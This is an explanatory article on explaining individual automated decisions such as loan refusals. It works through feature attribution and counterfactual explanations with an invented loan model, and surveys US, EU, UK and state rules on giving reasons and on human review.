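# Explaining individual automated decisions and requiring human review

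## Automated decisions about individuals and what people ask of them

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that is based on the output of a model. A model here is a program that turns information about the person into a number, a category or a recommendation. The outcome may take effect automatically or only after an employee approves it. Landlords, employers, courts, public agencies, insurers and police forces use AI systems for such decisions, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), an overview by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Other systems apply fixed rules without AI.

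Someone who receives a refusal, a low mark or a fraud flag may want to know which facts counted, what would have changed the result, and whether a human will review the case. Researchers have developed two main families of methods for answering the first two questions. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output, compared with a reference person or group called the baseline. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have led the same model to a different outcome. Existing laws address parts of all three questions. EU and UK law provides for human review of some decisions, and US lenders must send refused applicants a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice.

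How much this helps the person affected depends on whether the explanations accurately describe the model and whether human reviewers improve the decisions, neither of which can be assumed.

### From data to outcome

The process starts with data, such as an application form, bank records or a credit bureau's file. Software converts the data into features, the individual inputs to a model, such as income or the number of missed payments. The model combines the features into a score. The organisation sets a threshold at which the outcome changes, for example from refusal to approval, and the applicant's outcome depends on which side of the threshold their score falls.

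*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes recruitment tools that analyse candidates' written applications and skills tests. The recruiter chooses weights for qualities that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and the tool gives each candidate a "fit" score. Hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard and choose who goes on to the next stage.

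Each step can fail separately. A credit file may contain a stranger's unpaid bill, the model may have learned a pattern that does not hold for this applicant, or the lender may have set the threshold higher than its own policy requires. Attributions and counterfactual explanations cover only how the features lead to the score or outcome, and they do not check whether the features are accurate. An explanation that cites three missed payments can therefore describe the model perfectly even if the applicant never missed those payments.

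Different organisations may also carry out different steps. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that banks then use alongside other data. Its new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, each worth points that a consumer can add up. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks and says that consumers and companies now see the same figure. But *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found other scoring models alongside it, including a separate one for mortgages. A mortgage applicant could therefore receive a correct account of one score while the bank relied on another.

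### A loan score and an essay mark

An invented loan model, small enough to work through by hand, makes the terms concrete. It calculates the score *s* as follows:

s = 40 + 10a + 10b + 30ab + (c − 20)

The variable *a* is 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 otherwise, *b* is 1 if the applicant has a clean payment record and 0 otherwise, and *c* is annual income in thousands. Approval requires a score of 70. The applicant has high debt, a blemished record and an income of 20, so *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 20. The score is 40, which is 30 points short. A reference applicant with the same income but low debt and a clean record scores 40 + 10 + 10 + 30 = 90.

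| Debt | Payment record | Score at an income of 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Blemished | 40 | Refusal |
| Low | Blemished | 50 | Refusal |
| High | Clean | 50 | Refusal |
| Low | Clean | 90 | Approval |

The term 30ab is the main reason the loan score is hard to attribute to individual features. It adds 30 points only when low debt and a clean record occur together, so the points each feature adds depend on the other. Low debt adds 10 points for someone with a blemished record and 40 for someone with a clean one. In a score like SCHUFA's, where each criterion carries its own points, a consumer can see what each one contributed. In the loan model, 50 points separate the applicant from the reference applicant, and 30 of them come from the combination of low debt and a clean record. Any attribution method needs a rule for dividing those 30 points between the two features, and the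 formula does not provide one.

Lenders' models can have hundreds of features and many interactions between them. A lender may also be able to build several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about the same applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Explaining why one model refused a loan therefore doesn't show whether another equally accurate model would have approved it.

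Some automated decisions are based on free text rather than a short list of facts, as when software marks a student's essay. One kind of program first computes features from the text, such as its length, the number of spelling errors and the range of vocabulary. Attributions for those features are easy to print, but they don't refer to the sentences the student wrote, and advice to use longer words may raise the mark without improving the essay. Another kind passes the text itself to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing to predict and produce words. The inputs are then hundreds of words whose effect depends on the words around them. Deleting one to see whether the mark changes may leave a broken sentence that no student would hand in.

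A language model can also write a comment that gives reasons for the mark. A student will probably take this comment for an explanation, but it is more output from the same program and may not describe how the program produced the mark.

### Where a human may stand

A human reviewer is someone who is assigned to check an automated decision and has the power to change it. An override occurs when the reviewer replaces the model's recommendation with another decision. People can also take part in decisions without being reviewers in this sense, and their role affects what an applicant can expect from them.

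Decisions about individuals vary in how much they rely on a model. At one end, a loan officer reads the file and decides alone, with no model. In a second arrangement, a model advises the person who decides. A judge who sees a defendant's calculated risk of reoffending, for example, still has to weigh it against the rest of the case and pass sentence. In a third, the model proposes an outcome in every case, and a reviewer must approve each one before it takes effect. In the last, the model decides, and a person reviews the decision only if someone objects. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the example of a bank that sets credit card limits in real time and sends a case to an employee only when a customer challenges the result.

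The phrase "human in the loop" does little to distinguish these arrangements. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects that it suggests safety without saying what the human does or whether that has any effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test by asking what happens if the human does nothing. The human is a "gate" if no decision is made, and a "switch" if the decision goes ahead anyway and the human can only stop or change it. The judge is a gate, and so is an official who must sign every refusal. An official who has ten minutes to veto a refusal before the system sends it is a switch, even though the two officials' jobs may look alike from the outside. By the same test, an appeal reviewer is also a kind of switch, but one that the applicant has to activate by appealing.

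Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every case can do so without exercising any judgment, while a well-prepared supervisor who intervenes only occasionally may protect people better. The ICO's recruitment work gives an example. A manager trained to review every candidate's answers receives them with a red, amber or green score. In practice the manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager formally handled every candidate.

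Under the ICO's draft guidance, "human involvement" requires more than a person's presence. The person should have the authority and discretion to change the decision, understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases will never be checked. A companion page, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes this involvement from "human intervention", a review that the affected person requests after a solely automated decision. An organisation that promises "human review" may mean either.

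### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers how a model generally behaves. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses credit applications as an example. A local explanation covers why a particular application failed, and a global one covers how the system weighs income and credit history.

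A leaflet about how a model works in general can mislead an applicant about their own case, even if every sentence in it is true. "Payment history matters a great deal" is a fair description of the loan model, since a clean record is worth 40 points to anyone with low debt. But the refused applicant has high debt, so a clean record is worth only 10 points to them. The ICO makes a similar distinction when it tells organisations to give information about the actual outcome and not simply repeat the description of the system in their privacy notice.

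*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, connects local explanations with one person's challenge to an official, and global explanations with a group's challenge to the institution and its policy. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) treat whether anyone should use a model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Evidence for justification comes from the model's track record across many people. Experts have to produce that evidence, and an applicant with one refusal letter cannot assess it.

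### What an explanation is for

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced counterfactual explanations to this field in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed that an explanation should help the affected person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result in future. An explanation can also serve a fourth purpose, helping a human reviewer check the decision.

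What a person needs in order to understand a decision depends on what puzzles them. After SCHUFA introduced its new score, consumers complained to German consumer organisations that their ratings had fallen although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One of them, quoted in a report by the national consumer federation vzbv (2026), called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Anyone could recalculate the new score from twelve published criteria. Those criteria explain the current score, but they do not explain why the same circumstances earned a better rating under the old formula or show that the new rating is deserved.

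Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Such advice has to concern something the person can change, unlike their age. It also assumes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts the decision as sound and trusts the advice to reflect how the model works.

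Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for its reversal. The applicant suspects an error, which the organisation may have reasons to hide. Huang and Grote argue that one counterfactual explanation cannot be expected both to support a challenge and to show the applicant what to change, because the features that matter for a challenge, such as race or age, tend to be ones that nobody can readily change. In their example, a candidate named Kenji would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The first fact is useful career advice and the second is grounds for a complaint, but the employer could disclose only the first without saying anything false.

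Researchers disagree about how much a person needs to know to contest a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts require of explanations, argues that people must know how the model works and why it produced the decision before they can contest it. Wachter and colleagues hold that none of their three aims for explanations requires an account of the model's internal logic, since a person can act once they know which external facts the decision depended on. Huang and Grote agree that the information need not cover the model's internal logic, but they consider counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to find errors in data.

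The loan example supports them on that last point. Suppose the refused applicant has in fact always paid on time, so that *b* should be 1. The statement that a higher income would have brought approval is true but doesn't mention the payment record. A list of the data used would expose the mistake at once, and the ICO's guidance includes the data processed and the period it covered among the things a loan applicant might need. But correcting the record raises the score only from 40 to 50, so the refusal stands. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. This applicant has enough evidence for a review but not enough to overturn the refusal, unless something else in the file is also wrong.

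All these uses depend on fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. If the explanation is inaccurate, an applicant may spend a year paying off debt that did not cause the rejection, or drop a complaint that would have succeeded.

A faithful explanation can direct a reviewer to the feature that most needs checking, but the reviewer also needs the original facts and any new evidence from the applicant. The ICO asks organisations to provide access to both. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can give people false confidence in a flawed model. This would strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses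 in tasks that involved making decisions.

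## What the law requires by way of reasons and human review

In 1976, Congress gave refused borrowers in the United States a right to be told the reasons, whether a person or a program makes the decision. They have no right to have a person review the case. The main protections in European data protection law apply only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation can try to escape them by having an employee sign each decision.

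### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for an adverse action, such as refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and may either state the reasons or explain how to obtain them.

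The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, gives its official interpretation of the notice rules in *Comment for 1002.9*. Lenders must disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored. The rules set no fixed number, but the bureau thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender must name a factor even if its link to repayment would puzzle the applicant, as the age of a car might. It need not explain how or why the factor counted, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short.

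The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relies on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Listing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision.

Regulation B also leaves lenders some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who passed narrowly, or with the average among all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant earns 10 points for payment record and 10 for income. Applicants who passed narrowly average 15 and 22, so the larger shortfall is in income. All applicants average 28 and 20, so by that comparison the larger shortfall is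 in payment record. In a model with hundreds of features, the choice of average can determine which factors appear in the notice.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. But in the invented loan model, 30 points depend on debt and payment record together. A notice to the refused applicant might list "level of debt" and "payment record". If the applicant then paid off the debt and reapplied, the score would be 50 and the lender would refuse again.

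Two CFPB circulars applied the notice rules to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau told lenders not to use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and said that failing to understand their own model was no defence. It warned in a footnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

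The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms. A lender may not tick the closest item if it does not match the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop they used, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

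The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The bureau said it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and observes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice contains no criticism of their content or conclusions.

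The duty to give reasons still applies, because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B from July 2026, but *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists three changes, which concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's detailed explanation of how the duty applies to complex models, including the warning about approximations. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law, and applicants can sue.

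### The dispute over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

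Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding by itself.

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the new law would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had considered putting this right in the binding text but left it in the non-binding recital. They also read "logic involved" to mean how a system works in general. On that reading, a bank would have to describe its scoring system but not tell an applicant why the system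 refused them.

Selbst and Powles defended the right in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether to interpret the law by its wording and drafting history, as the critics did, or by what the information was supposed to achieve.

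### Two judgments on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for information about the score and to erase some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

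The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

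The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so the protection applies even if the person has not objected. The CJEU sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, so the judgment did not itself make the scoring unlawful. The CJEU also did not define how much reliance on a score counts as strong. A bank that gives real weight to other evidence may fall outside the ruling, but having an employee involved is not enough on its own.

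The dispute over explanation reached the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found this inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the court's decision considered the information sufficient, and the customer sued again.

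An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed requiring Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these disclosures.

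The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. Its reasoning, close to that of Selbst and Powles, was that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The right is therefore settled in EU law, at least for solely automated decisions.

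According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. Two of the three also denied that year that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The court suggested this form of explanation without requiring it, and left open which change an organisation should mention. In the loan model, an income of 50 would have led to approval, and so would low debt combined with a clean record. Both statements are true, but they would lead the applicant to try to change different things.

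Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, an organisation that claims a trade secret, or says that disclosure would reveal other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did.

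EU and US law both require an explanation to reflect how the decision was actually made. The CJEU refers to what was "actually applied", and Regulation B similarly requires the factors "actually considered or scored". A plausible explanation that misdescribes the model would not meet either requirement.

### Newer rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, applies more broadly than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and can express a view. The consumer can also request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

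The EU's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, recruitment, marking students' work and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and disregard or override their output. It does not require those people to review each decision, although it generally requires two people to verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official made the final choice, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

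The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's proposal for the delay did not include the chapter containing Article 86. But it did postpone the Act's definition of a high-risk system, on which Article 86 depends, so Article 86's present effect is uncertain.

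In February 2026, the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow solely automated decisions more freely than the GDPR does, though they keep tight limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant decision in this way must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but it does not bind them.

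California's privacy regulator has issued rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing and lending. The main duties begin in January 2027. People will be able to ask about the logic of the technology and how a business used its output in their case. They will generally also have a right to opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The state's privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal law, so many loan decisions fall outside these rules.

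Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect and in May 2026 passed a narrower one, whose duties apply from January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about credit, employment and housing. After an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can correct wrong data and request human review, which the organisation must provide where commercially reasonable. The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to the trade publication PYMNTS (*Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

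| Law | Trigger | What the organisation must explain | Human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or another adverse action, automated or not | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four | Never | In force |
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | On request in cases of contract or consent | In force |
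| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment involving automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | On request | Applicable since 20 November |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | High-risk system; for Article 86, also a significant adverse decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | General oversight, but no individual right to a review | Article 14 postponed to December 2027; effect of Article 86 uncertain |
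| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | On request | In force since February |
| California: automated decision rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The logic and how the business used the output, on request | On appeal, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | Main duties from January 2027 |
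| Colorado: 2026 law | Technology that materially influences an important decision | The decision and the technology's role, after an adverse outcome | On request, where commercially reasonable | Duties from January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a human to review every automated decision before it takes effect. Where they provide for individual review, the affected person usually has to ask for it.

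### When human involvement is meaningful

Under the 2018 joint guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, a decision remains subject to Article 22 if an employee routinely applies a computer's output without any real influence on the result. Like the ICO's later draft guidance, the guidelines require the reviewer to have authority to change the decision and to consider the relevant data.

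The newer rules put similar tests into binding law. Under the UK's Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). California's rules require the human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it alongside other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer with that authority who sees only a score would fail this test, as would one who reads the whole file but is not allowed to depart from the score.

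A signature does not meet these tests if the employee would have signed whatever the file contained, because the model has determined the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

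Genuine human involvement in a decision may reduce the applicant's legal rights. If a loan officer properly weighs a score against the rest of the file, the decision may no longer be solely automated, and the applicant may lose the GDPR's guaranteed rights to an explanation and to contest the outcome. The Consumer Credit Directive protects applicants for consumer loans in this situation, since its rights apply even when an employee makes the decision. A rejected job applicant in the EU has no equivalent protection unless Article 86 of the AI Act applies.

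## How feature attribution is calculated

The CFPB's two methods for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal compare the applicant's points for each feature with an average, so they work only if each feature has its own points. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients extend this comparison to models whose features interact by dividing the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the features. LIME instead approximates the model near the applicant with a simpler model.

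In the loan example, the refused applicant scores 40 and the reference applicant 90. Their incomes are equal, so the methods must divide the −50-point difference across debt and payment record, including the 30 points that depend on both.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among members whose contributions depend on who else takes part. Applied to a model, the rule divides the score among the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed applying it this way in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing these shares.

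The calculation starts with a value *v*(*S*) for every set of features *S*, which is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's. The score is 90 when the set is empty, 50 when it contains only debt or only payment record, and 40 when it contains both. Adding income to any of these sets does not change the score.

A feature's marginal contribution is the change in a set's value when that feature is added. This change depends on which features are already in the set, so Shapley's rule averages it over every possible order of adding the features.

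| Order of change | Debt | Payment record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then record | −40 | −10 | −50 |
| Record, then debt | −10 | −40 | −50 |
| Average | −25 | −25 | −50 |

Income can join at any point, which makes six orders in all, but it contributes 0 in each. The applicant's attributions are therefore −25 for debt, −25 for payment record and 0 for income. For a model with *d* features, the attribution of feature *i* is:

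φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, means that the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output, here 40 − 90. Symmetry means that two features receive equal attributions if they make the same contribution to every set. The third axiom is that a feature that never changes the output receives zero. Linearity means that if a lender averages the scores of two models, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions in the two models.

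The loan model shows how the axioms lead to a single answer. Linearity allows each term of the formula to be treated separately. Only debt affects the term 10a, so debt receives the full −10 from it, and payment record likewise receives −10 from 10b. The term 30ab falls from 30 to 0 as soon as either feature worsens, so the two features are interchangeable in that term and receive −15 each. Each feature's total is therefore −25. The equal split of 30ab follows from the symmetry axiom, which is a judgment about how to share credit and isn't required by the lender's formula.

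*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. It showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number per feature. Within this class, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two further properties: a feature that is missing from the input must receive zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. The theorem takes the value function *v* as given, so it determines how to divide the gap between the prediction and the baseline, but not which baseline to use or how to fill in absent features.

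### What the loan attributions mean

An applicant who sees "debt: −25" would gain only 10 points by paying off the debt, not the 25 they might expect, because they would still have a blemished record. The attribution averages this 10-point effect with the 40-point effect that debt has for someone with a clean record.

Income has an attribution of zero because the applicant and the reference applicant earn the same amount. But each extra thousand in income adds a point, and an income of 50 would be enough for approval. A notice that listed the features with the most negative attributions would omit the only feature that could reverse the refusal if it alone changed.

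Completeness does not help find changes that would take the applicant across the threshold, because the attributions add up to the 50-point difference between two people, while the applicant is 30 points short of the threshold. Counterfactual explanations are used to find such changes.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs no access to the model's internal workings, only the ability to submit inputs and receive outputs. It has four steps:

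1. Perturb the input by making many copies with randomly chosen parts changed. For a text, this means deleting words.
2. Query the model for its output on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues used the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and the user sets the width σ.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, usually with a limit on the number of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

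With income held at 20, the loan example has four possible inputs, with scores of 40, 50, 50 and 90. If the applicant's actual input has a weight of 1 and each changed feature multiplies the weight by *k*, the fitted coefficients for debt and payment record are both 10 + 30k/(1 + k).

| *k* | Coefficient for debt | Fitted score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 25 | 32.5 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 38.8 |
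| Close to 0 | Close to 10 | Close to 40 |

The coefficients are positive because they describe a move from high debt to low debt. With equal weights, LIME gives the same 25 points as the Shapley calculation. As the weights concentrate on the applicant, the coefficient approaches 10, the actual gain from paying off the debt alone. The choice of width therefore affects the answer, and it cannot be derived from the formula for the score. The last column shows that the linear model can also misstate the applicant's own score, which is 40. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rough judgment and that its explanations could therefore violate completeness or consistency.

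LIME can still expose serious flaws in a model that its accuracy score does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one result gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

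### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. If debt and payment record could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient at the applicant's values would be 10 for debt, 10 for payment record and 1 per thousand of income. Unlike the Shapley values, the gradient shows that income affects the output.

A gradient describes the model at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire rise. Similarly, if a credit model's risk estimate stopped rising after the third missed payment, the gradient for missed payments would be zero for someone with five.

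Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two values of the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here *F* is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Along the line from the reference applicant to the refused applicant, *a* and *b* both equal 1 − α. The gradient for debt is 10 + 30b, which falls from 40 to 10 and averages 25. The debt variable changes by −1, so its attribution is −25. Payment record also receives −25, and income receives 0 because it does not change. Completeness always holds, because adding up the gradients along a path gives the total change in the output.

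Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the loan example, but they can differ. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and the other on collateral. Both amounts are 0 at the baseline, and the applicant's are 1 for income and 3 for collateral. The income amount is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole offer of 1 to income. Shapley values attribute half to each, because neither amount raises the offer until the other has also risen. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the mathematical version of this example, say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

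They also argued that their axioms single out Integrated Gradients among methods that follow one path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It provides four new sets of axioms that uniquely identify Integrated Gradients within a stated class of methods. These proofs show which assumptions lead to the method, but a user still has to decide whether to accept those assumptions.

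The straight line from the baseline can pass through inputs unlike anything the model normally receives. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested this with an artificial function that had a small bump far from the point they were explaining. When they moved the bump across the line, the attributions changed substantially, although the bump was still far from the point. Shapley values don't use this line, but calculating them involves switching features one at a time, which can also create unrealistic combinations.

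Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, which is manageable even for a large neural network. It does not suit decision trees, because their outputs change in jumps and have a gradient of zero almost everywhere else. Many credit models consist of decision trees, and SHAP is the usual choice for these.

### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact Shapley calculation requires a value for every set of features, and *d* features form 2ᵈ sets. The loan model has eight sets, and a model with 20 features has about a million. A model with 652 features has about 10¹⁹⁶, which is too many for any computer to evaluate.

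One solution is to group the features. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) sort credit data into six groups, which can be combined into only 64 sets. They compare each refused applicant with 50 others, so an exact calculation for one applicant takes 3,200 runs of the model. Their group for revolving credit (borrowing such as credit cards) contains the balance, the limit and the share of the limit in use. Changing one of these without the others could produce a record that no applicant could have. But a large attribution for revolving credit doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

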